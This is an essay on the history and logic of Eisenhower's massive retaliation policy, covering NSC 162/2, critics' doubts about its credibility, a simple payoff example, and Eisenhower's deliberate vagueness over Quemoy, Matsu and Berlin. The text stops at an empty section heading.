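# Strategic ambiguity and the threat that leaves something to chance as defenses of massive retaliation

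## Massive retaliation and the doubt about its credibility

In January 1954 the United States declared a policy of massive retaliation, under which it would answer aggression, even if limited, with nuclear strikes at places of its own choosing. President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to deter the Soviet Union and China without paying for armies large enough to meet them everywhere. Critics doubted almost at once that an American president would start a nuclear war over a small one, particularly when the Soviet Union could strike back. Strategists call this the problem of credibility, and officials and theorists spent much of the Cold War looking for answers to it. The problem also applies to newer threats, including those in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal that states deter one another's bids for dominance in artificial intelligence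 by threatening to sabotage them.

### The New Look

Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and inherited the war in Korea, a large rearmament program and a federal deficit. At a press conference on 30 April he said that military and economic affairs each had their own logic. A government that followed one without the other, he argued, would end up with doubtful military strength or an economy too precarious to support its forces. According to *A New Look for National Security*, a chapter in a history from Cornell University Press, the statement belongs to the first stage of what became Eisenhower's defense policy, the New Look. That policy cut conventional forces and relied more on nuclear weapons to limit cost.

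Dulles had sketched three possible policies toward the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower approved a plan to have a separate team argue for each one. Officials called the exercise Operation Solarium, after the White House room where they planned it. The teams worked for more than five weeks at the National War College and reported to Eisenhower on 16 July 1953.

Task Force A defended containment, the existing policy of stopping Soviet expansion while waiting for the Soviet system to weaken from within. Its chairman was George Kennan, the diplomat whose writings had inspired containment. By Kennan's account, Dulles had fired him three months earlier. Task Force B proposed to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and treat any advance of Soviet forces across it as the start of a general war, in which the United States would use its full power, including nuclear weapons. Its members expected this to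 save money, because the threat would end peripheral wars like the one in Korea. Task Force C wanted to roll Soviet power back out of Eastern Europe and East Asia, which carried the greatest risk of war of the three proposals.

Eisenhower rejected rollback and kept containment, but he relied more heavily on nuclear deterrence. Massive retaliation most resembles Task Force B's proposal, though that team described its line as supporting existing policy, not replacing it. Even Kennan's team had suggested that the United States consider announcing that it was free to use atomic weapons against local aggression. By the summer of 1953, two of the three groups accepted reliance on nuclear threats but differed over how automatic the threat should be.

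The reason for this reliance was mostly economic. NSC 162/2, the basic policy statement that Eisenhower's National Security Council (1953) adopted that October, argued that excessive government spending leads to inflationary deficits or repressive taxes. By its reasoning, inflation erodes savings and confidence in the currency, heavy taxes weaken the incentive to work and invest, and either one slows the growth on which military production depends. The deficit for fiscal year 1953 had reached $9.4 billion with tax rates near their wartime peak. NSC 162/2 acknowledged that nobody could say in advance at what level of spending serious damage would begin.

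Eisenhower worried more about how long Americans would bear the burden. According to the National Security Council's record of its meeting of 7 October 1953, he repeatedly said that they would accept almost any sacrifice for a year, or two, or three, but that no eloquence would persuade them to accept it indefinitely. After those few years the government would have to compel them, with general mobilization and controls on the economy. The United States could "lick the whole world", he told the Council, if it were willing to adopt Hitler's system. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, said more bluntly that the government could squeeze money out of the country for five years but not for twenty.

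Several people in the room disagreed, including Dulles. He objected that no one had yet estimated the cost of defending the allied countries, so a decision to balance the budget first would be "reached in the dark". Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, said it would be a terrible day if the government ever told the public that a balanced budget came ahead of national defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had argued that the country must defeat the external threat even if doing so changed its way of life. Eisenhower thought the Chiefs were at least candid about the sacrifice involved. The Council settled on meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy or undermining the country's values and institutions, and NSC 162/2 opens with this formula.

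### What NSC 162/2 committed the government to

Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2 on 30 October 1953. Its central military provision called for a strong posture "with emphasis on the capability of inflicting massive retaliatory damage" by offensive striking power. It also called for forces ready to move quickly against Soviet aggression and hold vital areas, and an industrial base fit for a general war, all at "the lowest feasible cost".

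The participants quarreled over one word in that provision, which shows that they knew how much they were changing. The Joint Chiefs wanted a posture that would "include emphasis" on retaliation, which would have left room to emphasize other things as well. According to the National Security Council's record of 29 October 1953, Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, warned against relying on striking power alone and pointed out that the country's commitments abroad had not shrunk. Eisenhower kept the stronger wording. He said that deterring war mattered even more than winning one and that no other deterrent compared with this one, so "why don't we therefore say what we mean to emphasize?" When an aide asked whether to note the Defense Department's dissent, he refused with some heat, saying that the Chiefs were advisers and the decision was his.

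At the same meeting, Dulles gave an example that anticipates his later speech. The United States had promised to go to war if the Soviet Union attacked a NATO country, but it had not promised to fight there. If the Soviets invaded Norway, he said, the United States would be much more likely to retaliate somewhere else, where the military advantage was clear.

The National Security Council judged that allied forces could inflict heavy losses on an attack on Western Europe but could not stop a full-scale Soviet offensive from overrunning it. It therefore held that the major deterrent there was the United States' "manifest determination" to use its atomic capability and massive retaliatory power. Paragraph 39b provided that in the event of hostilities the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". The Council ordered that this policy stay secret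 until it had considered the matter further, and officials were soon disputing what the sentence meant.

### The speech of 12 January 1954

Dulles gave the public its version ten weeks later, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. As Dulles (1954), in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, told the story, American policy since the war had consisted largely of emergency measures that its enemies had forced on it. If an enemy could choose the time, place and method of fighting, and the United States always answered directly and locally, then it had to be ready in the Arctic and the tropics, in Asia, the Near East and Europe, by land, sea and air, and with both old and new weapons. Security at home and abroad was already costing over $50 billion a year. He cited projected deficits of $9 billion for 1953 and $11 billion for 1954. (The second figure is well above the $3.8 billion that NSC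 162/2 had estimated for fiscal 1954; Dulles was apparently describing the course the administration had inherited.)

The remedy was to rely more on "deterrent power" and less on "local defensive power". Dulles compared this to how a town protects itself. Householders lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home, because they count on a community able to punish burglars. Similarly, a potential aggressor with manpower to spare should know that he could not confine the contest to manpower. Dulles said the basic decision was to rely mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", with weapons and in places that the United States would choose.

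John Foster Dulles did not use the phrase "massive retaliation" in his 1954 speech, as a review essay in the Claremont Review of Books points out. He spoke of "massive retaliatory power" as a further deterrent that would reinforce local defenses, and he said that local defense would always be important. He did not mention nuclear weapons, although his listeners understood that he meant them. As examples, he attributed the Korean armistice of 1953 to the enemy's fear that the fighting might spread beyond the limits the enemy had chosen, and he repeated a warning that open Chinese aggression in Indochina might have grave consequences elsewhere.

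A ten-week debate followed, which TIME's *The New Focus* (1954) called "a confused discussion". Vice President Richard Nixon (1954), in a radio address published as *Richard Nixon on US military strategy*, defended the policy more sharply than Dulles had. He said the Kremlin planned to bankrupt the United States by drawing it into little wars all over the world. He also said the administration would rely on mobile retaliatory power against the "major sources of aggression" instead of letting the communists nibble the country to death. Others in the administration played down the change, and Eisenhower himself said the doctrine was not new.

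Dulles qualified it too. TIME's *Emphasis on Capacity* reports a press conference at which he denied ever having said that the United States would retaliate instantly. He said it might do so where conditions called for it, but the essential thing was to have the capacity. This is a fair reading of his text, which does speak of a capacity. But no one seriously doubted that American bombers could reach their targets, and the question was whether a president would send them.

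Historians have been unsure how much of a strategy the speech contained. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, collects several of their views. Michael Howard judged in 1970 that massive retaliation was best seen as a political expedient, or even as a diplomatic communication. Lawrence Freedman thought in 1981 that it looked backward and explained how the United States ought to have fought in Korea. Either could be right about the motives, but the logical difficulty would remain, since a threat made for budgetary reasons still has to work as a threat.

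### Deterrence, punishment and credibility

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that he is better off not taking some action. Deterrence by denial makes the action unlikely to succeed, for example by garrisoning a border strongly enough to hold it. Deterrence by punishment threatens costs that outweigh the gain, whether or not the action succeeds. Dulles's contrast between local defensive power and deterrent power roughly matches this distinction, and his example of a town with few guards and a good police force relies on punishment. The United States also relied on punishment in Europe, where the National Security Council had conceded that American policy could not stop the Soviet army from taking territory.

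The methods require the adversary to believe different things. Troops already in position will presumably fight when attacked. A threat of punishment depends on a decision that the threatening government will make after the attack, when it may see things differently. Credibility is the degree to which the adversary believes that the threat would be carried out, so a government can lack it while fully intending to retaliate, or have plenty of it while bluffing.

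A threat's credibility also depends on where the attack it is meant to deter would fall. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling drew what he called a very tentative line at the national boundary. Threats to defend the homeland are inherently credible, even unspoken, but a government has to make its threats to fight abroad credible. It must have the intention to fight, perhaps deliberately acquire it, and communicate it to others. Massive retaliation was almost entirely extended deterrence, meaning threats made to protect an ally or a third country, so it required the United States to accept danger at home on behalf of people elsewhere. NSC 162/2 lists the places where an attack would bring the United States into war under existing treaties or policies: the NATO countries, West Germany, Berlin, Japan, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand, the Latin American republics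 and South Korea. It adds that an attack on Indochina or Formosa (Taiwan) would probably compel a military reaction, "either locally at the point of attack or generally" against the aggressor.

### The objection

Strategists associate the credibility objection above all with the political scientist William Kaufmann and his essay "The Requirements of Deterrence" (1954). The essay was also a chapter of *Military Policy and National Security*, a book he edited (Foundation for Economic Education, *Book Review*, 1956). The documents of 1953 and 1954 contain support for each of the objection's few premises.

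The threat was out of proportion to the attacks that worried the administration. These were limited wars like those in Korea and Indochina, while the punishment was the destruction of cities. The archive Teaching American History attributes *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (March 1954) to the political scientist Hans J. Morgenthau. In this critique, Morgenthau accepted that no government in its senses would begin a local war if it knew that retaliation would reduce its industrial and population centers to rubble. But an aggressor may not be certain of this. The larger the gap between offense and punishment, the more reason it has to doubt that the punishment will come.

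The Soviet ability to strike back also cast doubt on the threat. Morgenthau wrote that atomic retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a power with a monopoly of the weapon or a vast superiority in it. He asked what would happen if the other side could "retaliate against the retaliation", or prevent it by attacking first. NSC 162/2 already stated that the Soviet Union had enough bombs and aircraft to do serious damage to the United States, if its crews flew one-way missions, and that it might soon be able to deal a crippling blow.

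Carrying out a threat of massive retaliation would hurt the threatening government more than the loss that provoked it. A government that loses a distant territory has lost something valuable, but retaliating would make the territory no safer and would put the government's own cities at risk. Arms Control Wonk quotes Bernard Brodie, one of the first civilian nuclear strategists, asking where the government would "summon the courage – or brashness" for such conduct.

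The last step in the argument is that Soviet leaders could see as clearly as Americans how much harm retaliation would bring on the United States, and could choose their provocations accordingly. Critics of the New Look, including the army general Maxwell Taylor, predicted that communist states would use "salami slice" tactics, taking a little at a time in the "gray areas" of the world where no single loss would justify a nuclear war. The objection therefore undermines the new part of the policy, the claim that nuclear striking power could also stand in for local defense against small attacks, but leaves deterrence of an all-out attack on the United States largely intact.

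NSC 162/2, a top-secret National Security Council paper written before Dulles's speech, anticipated this problem. It foresaw a stage of "atomic plenty" in which neither side could prevent the other's retaliation. Fear of atomic war should still inhibit local aggression, it said, but growing Soviet capability might weaken that effect at the periphery. The more ruinous such a war became for each side, it argued, the less the United States could use the threat of one to stop small attacks. This is nearly the critics' argument, but the paper still committed the government to the policy. The Council most likely thought this problem was some years away, while the budget problem was immediate.

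### A small example

Suppose that the Soviet Union is considering an attack on a territory that the United States has promised to protect. The figures below are invented and measure gains and losses in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Result for the United States | Result for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack; the United States does nothing | −10 | +10 |
| Attack; the United States retaliates and the Soviet Union cannot strike back | −5 | −100 |
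| Attack; the United States retaliates and the Soviet Union strikes back | −100 | −100 |

While the United States has a nuclear monopoly, it loses 10 if it does nothing after a Soviet attack and 5 if it retaliates, so it retaliates. Soviet leaders foresee this and do not attack, because they would get −100 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Once the Soviet Union can strike back, the United States still loses 10 by doing nothing but loses 100 by retaliating, so it does nothing. Soviet leaders foresee this too, so they attack and gain 10. The American threat and the harm threatened are the same in both cases, but the United States has an incentive to carry out the threat only in the first.

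A threat of massive retaliation is credible in itself only when carrying it out would be better for the United States than accepting the loss. Otherwise, the United States would want to be committed to always retaliating, in order to deter attacks, but would prefer not to retaliate once an attack had happened.

The example also shows what the New Look gave up. If the United States also has a conventional defense, fighting locally gives it a payoff of −6 and leaves the Soviet Union 5 worse off than if it had never attacked. Faced with an attack, the United States now prefers fighting locally to doing nothing (−10) or nuclear war (−100). The Soviet Union expects this and does not attack. Local defense deters here, although it hurts the attacker far less than a nuclear strike would, because the United States would actually choose it. The drawback that troubled Eisenhower is that the country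 has to pay for the troops every year, whether or not anyone attacks.

Morgenthau made the same point without numbers. Before the New Look, the United States could meet a local attack by doing nothing, by resisting on the spot, or by striking at its source with atomic bombs. The new policy shrank the middle option, and the administration was already eliminating three army divisions and cutting the navy by 100,000 men. Morgenthau feared that a president left with the two extremes would be more tempted to use the bomb. Brodie drew the opposite conclusion and in 1973 called massive retaliation a doctrine of nonintervention. Both thought the policy weakened the middle option, but they disagreed about which extreme a frightened government would choose. The figures above favor Brodie, but Morgenthau's worry does not assume that a government calculates well.

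### Where the objection can be resisted

Soviet leaders in the example know for certain what the United States will do. If they instead assign a probability *p* to American retaliation, an attack brings them −100 with probability *p* and +10 with probability 1 − *p*, an average of 10 − 110*p*. That average is negative when *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. In general, an attacker who stands to gain *G* and to suffer harm *H* stays put if he thinks the chance of punishment is higher than *G*/(*G* + *H*). A threat as large as nuclear war can therefore deter without being very believable. Critics of massive retaliation have to show that its credibility falls below a threshold that may be quite low, which is harder than showing that retaliation would be irrational.

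By doing nothing, the United States may also lose more than the territory is worth. Eisenhower thought so. In a letter to Winston Churchill quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he called each further retreat a triple defeat: the West loses a potential ally, its enemy gains a recruit, and neutral countries begin to doubt American pledges. Even if this triples the American loss in the example from 10 to 30, retaliation, with a loss of 100, is still the worse choice. The argument from reputation narrows the gap but closes it only for a government that values the distant territory about as much as its own cities, and an adversary will find it hard to believe that any government does.

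The historical record does not settle the matter. The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war, and the same review essay concedes that the New Look was arguably successful for that reason. But peace would also have been likely if Soviet leaders had no wish to attack. NSC 162/2 judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war deliberately through mid-1955, citing the change of leadership after Stalin's death and unrest in Eastern Europe as well as American retaliatory power. Tests of the doctrine came in lesser confrontations, in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and 1958 and over Berlin from 1958.

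Defenders of nuclear threats developed three answers to the doubt about credibility, and each addresses a different part of it. Strategic ambiguity, which Eisenhower practiced, means deliberately leaving unclear what would trigger a response, what the response would be, or whether it would come, so that an adversary cannot safely assume that the probability of retaliation is near zero. Schelling proposed the "threat that leaves something to chance", a threat that the person making it does not fully control. If a crisis can escalate into war without anyone deciding to start one, no president has to choose war deliberately. A tripwire force is a small force stationed where an attacker must hit it, so that an attack draws in the country that sent the force. A president who might have given up the territory must then decide how to respond to the deaths of American soldiers.

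## Eisenhower's vagueness about using nuclear weapons

Eisenhower began narrowing massive retaliation in public about two months after Dulles's speech. On 17 March 1954 a reporter asked him whether the policy meant bombing Moscow or Beijing. Eisenhower answered that he did not for a moment support launching an all-out war over a small attack on the edges of American interests. Jones recounts the exchange in *U.S. Nuclear Planning and “Massive Retaliation” in East Asia, 1953–1955* and credits Eisenhower with the central phrase of Dulles's speech, so Eisenhower was qualifying his own words. His answer ruled out all-out war over a small attack but left open what he would do instead, and reporters were still asking five years later.

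### Quemoy and Matsu, 1955

In September 1954 Communist China began shelling Quemoy. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, based on Formosa, still held Quemoy, Matsu and other small islands off the Chinese coast. The Joint Chiefs did not think the defense of Formosa required these islands, but Chiang had put some of his best troops on them, and Eisenhower worried that surrendering them would hurt Nationalist morale.

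In January 1955 Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to use American forces in the area. He and Dulles considered naming Quemoy and Matsu in the request, but Dulles decided it was better "not to nail the flag to the mast" (Alexander, *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*). Eisenhower's message of 24 January left open where and how American forces might fight, and Congress passed the resolution overwhelmingly. On 27 January the White House added that any use of American forces beyond immediate self-defense, or the direct defense of Formosa and the nearby Pescadores, would be Eisenhower's own decision, and that he had not delegated it. The notes to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, The White House, Washington, January 27, 1955* (1955) reproduce the statement. The public still did not know whether he would defend Quemoy or Matsu.

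Eisenhower and Dulles were more definite in private. According to Alexander, Dulles told Eisenhower on 6 March that defending the islands would require atomic weapons, and Eisenhower agreed to defend them. On 15 March Dulles told reporters he imagined that the United States would use tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets near the fighting, in any major clash anywhere in the world. The Charlotte News (1955) reported that he would not say whether this applied to Quemoy and Matsu.

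The next day, Charles von Fremd of CBS asked Eisenhower about Dulles's statement. Eisenhower began by saying he would not "pretend to foresee the conditions of any particular conflict", a disclaimer that later retellings tend to omit. *President Eisenhower's Rational For Using Nuclear Weapons* (WNU Editor, 2019) reprints it from a Politico article. Eisenhower then made the remark for which people remember the conference. As Joseph Harsch of the Christian Science Monitor repeated it to him a week later, he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons on strictly military targets, for strictly military purposes, "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

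Harsch was puzzled because on 12 January Eisenhower had said he could not conceive of the atomic bomb as a police weapon. Eisenhower gave a fairly clear answer on 23 March, according to the transcript in *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955). Police action restores order, he said, and nobody bombs a riot. War is the use of force to reach a decision, and in a war of any size he knew of no reason to hold back a weapon that could be limited to military use. But he also warned that atomic war was "too horrible for man to endure", and that a country that won by using the weapons indiscriminately would have nothing left with which to govern the territory it had conquered.

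Harsch tried again, noting that limited war, as in Korea, fell between a police action and a big war. He asked whether Eisenhower would use this kind of weapon if the United States fought the Chinese over Matsu and Quemoy and wanted to keep the fighting limited. "I must confess I cannot answer that question in advance", Eisenhower replied. He said that every war astonishes people in how it starts and how it is fought, and that a man who predicted what he would use, particularly the man responsible for deciding, would only show his ignorance of war.

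Eisenhower later presented this as a tactic. In his 1963 memoir, *Mandate for Change*, he recalled that his press secretary, James Hagerty, had passed on the State Department's advice to say nothing about the Formosa Strait. He said he told Hagerty not to worry, because he would just confuse the reporters if the question came up. The story is often used to illustrate deliberate vagueness, but it is his own recollection, eight years later, of a press conference that had turned out well. It also fits the transcript poorly. His distinction between war and police action and his refusal to decide in advance about the islands are both easy to follow, but he did not say whether a fight over Quemoy would be the kind of war in which the first principle applied.

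Eisenhower came closest to defending vagueness as a policy on 30 March 1955. A reporter described a general's proposal to tell Communist China that the United States would completely destroy it with atomic power if it took one more aggressive step. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) answered that further commitments about the area, by which he meant "commitments in terms of intention", would not serve the cause of peace. The White House did not release this answer for direct quotation at the time.

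### Berlin, 1959

In November 1958 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev demanded that the United States, Britain and France withdraw their troops from West Berlin, which he proposed to make a "free city". In March 1959 a reporter told Eisenhower that some allied officials in Berlin thought only the clearest warning of nuclear war would stop the Soviets, and asked whether the United States would use nuclear war, if necessary, to defend free Berlin. Eisenhower (1959) replied in *The President's News Conference*, "I don't know how you could free anything with nuclear weapons". He added that the allies had announced they would preserve their rights in the city, and that if the Soviets pushed matters to real hostilities, that would be the time to decide what to do.

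At the same news conference, Eisenhower had already said that the United States was "certainly not going to fight a ground war in Europe", where he said the Soviets had 175 divisions in the neighborhood and a few more American ones would make no difference. Peter Lisagor of the Chicago Daily News asked whether there was anything between a ground war and a nuclear one. Eisenhower replied that he had not called nuclear war a complete impossibility, but that destruction made a poor police force, and nobody throws hand grenades around the streets to protect people from thugs. He said that hundreds of nuclear explosions would be self-defeating, and that neither he nor anyone else knew what they would do to the Northern Hemisphere. He also said, however, that the United States would never back down on its rights.

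By the end of the half hour, Eisenhower had rejected a ground war, said that nuclear war would achieve nothing, and refused to retreat. Neither a listener in Moscow nor, apparently, Lisagor could have said what the United States would do if Soviet forces moved on Berlin.

Eisenhower's answers also had a domestic purpose. He was cutting 55,000 soldiers and marines whom Congress wanted to keep, and critics were using Berlin to argue against the cut. Insisting that extra ground troops would be useless in Europe helped him resist. If Congress forced the men on him, he said, he would have to put them some place where it was nice to keep them out of the way. His refusal to fight a ground war was therefore both a signal about Berlin and part of the long argument over the cost of defense that had produced the New Look.

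Eisenhower's remarks of 1955 and 1959 contradict each other less than they seem to, and he could have believed both. In 1955 he was discussing nuclear weapons that could be confined to military targets in a local war, and in 1959 a general nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about whether he thought a local nuclear war could stay limited.

### The dispute over paragraph 39b

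The government had a secret policy on the point Eisenhower would not discuss with reporters. It was the "other munitions" sentence in paragraph 39b of NSC 162/2, and officials could not agree on what it meant. The disagreement surfaced in a special committee of the State Department, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the bombs and kept custody of them. Each department then had to give Eisenhower its interpretation.

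Walter Bedell Smith gave the State Department's view in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (Smith, 1953). He argued that the paragraph was meant mainly to let the military plan on having nuclear weapons. He accepted that this meant transferring much of the custody to the Defense Department, but not that the Council had already decided to use the weapons in any hostilities that broke out. Smith wanted the president to decide "from case to case". In a limited war, the president would have to consider whether using nuclear weapons would widen the fighting, drive away American allies or make the enemy more likely to use its own atomic weapons strategically.

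He allowed for exceptions. There would be no question about retaliating after an "atomic Pearl Harbor," and it might become possible to authorize certain tactical uses in advance. Smith's denials suggest that the Defense Department read the paragraph as closer to a standing decision.

If paragraph 39b was a decision, commanders could drop plans for fighting without nuclear weapons, and a president facing a local attack would find the choice more or less made for him by his own government. That would have made the threat more believable and harder to control. On the State Department's reading, the president remained free to decide, and whether he would use nuclear weapons stayed in doubt.

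The dispute ended with an official interpretation in a memorandum dated 4 January 1954, eight days before Dulles spoke in New York. The Council kept the sentence and attached the interpretation to it. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1954), a summary of existing policy circulated that October, repeats the words about other munitions but makes them subject to the January memorandum. It also directs the United States to be ready to defeat local aggression "without necessarily initiating general war". Planners were to assume that the country would use every weapon it had in a general war.

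Later policy followed the State Department's position on who would decide. Paragraph 11 of NSC 5602/1, the basic policy paper of 15 March 1956 (reproduced on The President and the Bomb, a documentary site to which the historian Alex Wellerstein contributes), calls for integrating nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal. It states that the United States will use them in general war, and in operations short of general war, "as authorized by the President". After a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs on presidential authorization, Eisenhower approved an added sentence stating that he would also decide on any advance authorization.

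The Defense Department got part of what it wanted. The wording presumes that nuclear weapons will be used in small wars as well as large ones, subject to the president's authorization. The Council provided for the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons only in general war. An officer reading paragraph 11 in 1956 could reasonably have expected to fight a limited war with nuclear weapons, but could not have been sure that Eisenhower would authorize it.

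### Whom the vagueness kept uncertain

Officials wanted the Soviet and Chinese governments to be sure that the United States would respond to aggression with force, but unsure by what means. Under the policy that Lay summarized, the United States would warn them of this response, either in general terms or about specific areas, as the situation required. The Communists "must be convinced" that it would go as far as general war if its security demanded it.

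During the Quemoy crisis, Eisenhower left open whether he would defend the islands at all, but it was fairly easy to guess that he would use nuclear weapons if he did. Press' *Atomic War* (1955), a New Zealand newspaper report from April of that year, quoted a correspondent who thought the US government had put itself in a position where it could not defend the islands effectively without atomic weapons. Beijing could have reached the same conclusion.

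*Extracts From the Diary of James C Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1954) records that in December 1954 Dulles told Hagerty he had deliberately left open the possibility of blockading China to give himself leverage in bargaining with the Western allies. He could tell them that the United States wanted to act peacefully and needed their support.

The allies, though, got more reassurance about nuclear targets than the public did. According to Jones, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed at Bermuda with the British leaders, Churchill and Eden, that if China broke the Korean truce, American attacks would stay within an area that had some demonstrable relation to the Chinese attack. In May 1954 Dulles objected that the Joint Chiefs' preference for hitting the sources of Chinese power would lose key allies, and Eisenhower told the Chiefs to take care not to frighten America's friends with bellicose talk. NSC 5602/1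 later called for consulting appropriate allies before any decision to use nuclear weapons, if time permitted and the enemy had not attacked the United States or its forces.

American commanders were uncertain too, with perhaps the most dangerous results. In January 1954 the Joint Chiefs told the regional commands in East Asia to include nuclear weapons in their plans for responding to Chinese aggression. In April they explained that any atomic offensive must be "strictly limited", beginning with targets directly connected to the Chinese forces in the fighting. They also provided for a third phase, an enlarged atomic offensive to reduce China's capacity to make war, and insisted that this would be limited as well, without explaining how.

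General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command and its long-range bombers, complained that the phrase "limited war" defied precise definition and declined to rewrite his plan for China. When General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, reviewed a revised version that July, he found that the target list included numerous industrial complexes near large urban populations. Jones concludes that the vague guidance left LeMay ample room to keep planning a large-scale nuclear attack. Eisenhower could reserve the decision for himself, but in a crisis he would have had to choose among the plans his commanders had prepared, and LeMay's was much larger than anything Eisenhower had defended in public.

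The American public had the least information about Eisenhower's intentions. Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, took the March statements of Dulles and Eisenhower as a "dangerous new doctrine" of limited atomic war that might lead to national suicide, according to Press' *Use of Atom Weapons* (1955). He doubted that even tactical weapons were accurate enough to hit only military targets. Mansfield responded to Eisenhower's definite statements and gave little weight to his reservations, as most people probably did. Eisenhower seems to have disliked this impression. Time's *The Presidency* reports that he agreed with his defense secretary that Americans had done too much "atom rattling", and said that, in his own experience of war, big talk was not what other people feared.

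### Bluff, strategy or readiness

Evan Thomas argues in *Ike's Bluff* (2012) that Eisenhower threatened nuclear war to avoid fighting one, and kept his real intentions even from the people closest to him. The best evidence for this comes from the summer of 1958, when China again threatened the offshore islands. Eisenhower overruled some of his commanders and ordered them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait, according to The New York Sun's *Eisenhower Opposed Using Nuclear Weapons*, which draws on declassified Air Force documents. His remarks about a war too horrible to endure also support Thomas's account.

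The 1958 order covered a blockade, however, and Eisenhower might have given a different one if Chinese forces had landed on Quemoy. Military Strategy Magazine finds that he and his senior officials were willing that year to consider striking the Chinese mainland, and that American officials contemplated tactical nuclear strikes there to stop an invasion of the islands. These private deliberations suggest that Eisenhower was not merely bluffing, unless he was also bluffing his own advisers.

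Campbell Craig argues in *Destroying the Village* (1998) that Eisenhower set out to remove the option of limited war with the Soviet Union. If any such war had to become a general nuclear war, both governments and Eisenhower's own advisers would have to resolve every crisis without fighting. The 1959 news conference fits this reading well. Eisenhower dismissed the idea of a ground war, mocked the demand for more troops, and said that if existing ground forces could not handle a "brush war", it was no longer one, and people would have to think "in much, much bigger terms".

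Craig's argument fits the earlier record badly. In 1954 government policy was to be able to defeat local aggression without starting a general war, and in March 1955 Eisenhower described, with apparent approval, a war in which atomic weapons struck only military targets. Craig relies mainly on evidence from the later 1950s, when both sides had large thermonuclear arsenals, and Eisenhower may have changed his mind by then. But Eisenhower's belief that more ground troops in Europe were a waste of money explains much of the same evidence more simply. He would have resisted them whether or not he had a theory about limited war.

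Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy* (1991) and *A Constructed Peace* (1999), takes Eisenhower's statements more literally. He argues that Eisenhower was prepared to use nuclear weapons, and to use them early, particularly if the Soviet Union was about to attack Western Europe. The internal documents support this reading. In 1953 Eisenhower overruled the Joint Chiefs to keep a secret policy paper's emphasis on retaliation. He agreed to defend Quemoy and Matsu after hearing that it would take atomic weapons. NSC 5602/1 treats nuclear use as normal and provides for authorizing it in advance. Eisenhower could sound the same in public. Time quotes him calling the smaller atomic weapons "an almost routine part of our equipment nowadays".

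The January 1954 interpretation and the 1958 order are evidence against this. The interpretation kept paragraph 39b from settling the matter in advance. Eisenhower repeatedly made sure he would have the choice, and he did not use nuclear weapons in any of the recorded crises.

Trachtenberg and Thomas disagree partly because they focus on different cases. Trachtenberg writes mostly about a Soviet assault on Europe, where nobody in the government seems to have doubted that the United States would use nuclear weapons. Thomas's strongest evidence comes from smaller confrontations in which the United States had little at stake. Eisenhower could have been serious about using nuclear weapons to defend Europe and bluffing about Quemoy. On that view, only the threat against small attacks was a bluff, and that was the part of massive retaliation that critics such as Kaufmann and Morgenthau doubted.

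The documents don't establish whether Eisenhower would have used nuclear weapons in response to those small attacks, because no adversary made the kind of attack that would have forced him to decide. The private records are also weaker evidence than they seem. If Eisenhower was bluffing, he had reason to sound resolute even with his own officials, because an adviser who knew he would never use the bomb over Quemoy might have revealed it. In March 1955 Admiral Carney's prediction that China might soon attack Matsu reached the newspapers, and at the 30 March news conference a reporter complained that Eisenhower's aides were telling dinner companions whether the country was going to war.

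Eisenhower's expressions of horror are no more conclusive, since a commander can dread a weapon and still use it. He may also have had no settled intention for historians to find. He told Harsch that he could not know in advance what he would do, which was convenient to say but may also have been true.

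## Strategic ambiguity as a deterrent

Chinese leaders in 1955 could not tell what Eisenhower intended any better than historians can. Their uncertainty helped him if they took the chance of nuclear war seriously, whatever his intentions were. A government may be able to influence what an adversary expects without promising anything. Whether it succeeds depends on what it leaves unclear and how much the adversary can work out.

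### What a government can leave unclear

A government can be vague about which acts or places would bring a response. In early 1955, the public did not know whether the United States would defend Quemoy and Matsu.

A state can also be vague about what it would do. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, quotes William Perry, then secretary of defense, who said in 1996 that the United States chose not to specify its response to a chemical attack, but that it would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating". American officials called this policy calculated ambiguity.

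Finally, a government can leave unclear whether it would act at all. During the July 1914 crisis, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused to promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral or to give France and Russia any guarantee beyond their existing loose ties with Britain. The political scientist Brett Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, calls this perhaps the most famous of the vague commitments that people have blamed for wars.

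Ambiguity differs from both bluffing and secrecy. A bluff is a threat that the government does not intend to carry out, and it can be explicit. A government that makes an ambiguous threat may be bluffing, may mean it, or may not have decided. An ambiguous threat has to reach the adversary to have any effect, whereas a secret plan is kept from him and deters him only if he suspects it. The sentence in NSC 162/2 about using nuclear weapons like other munitions was secret, while Eisenhower's remarks to reporters were ambiguous.

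A threat can also promise retaliation without specifying its form, as Dulles's 1954 speech did. An adversary who believes such a threat knows that he will be punished and has to guess only how severely. Perry's statement was mostly of this kind. But when the possible responses range from air strikes to nuclear war, an adversary may be sure of air strikes and still doubt that nuclear weapons would be used.

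### The case for vagueness

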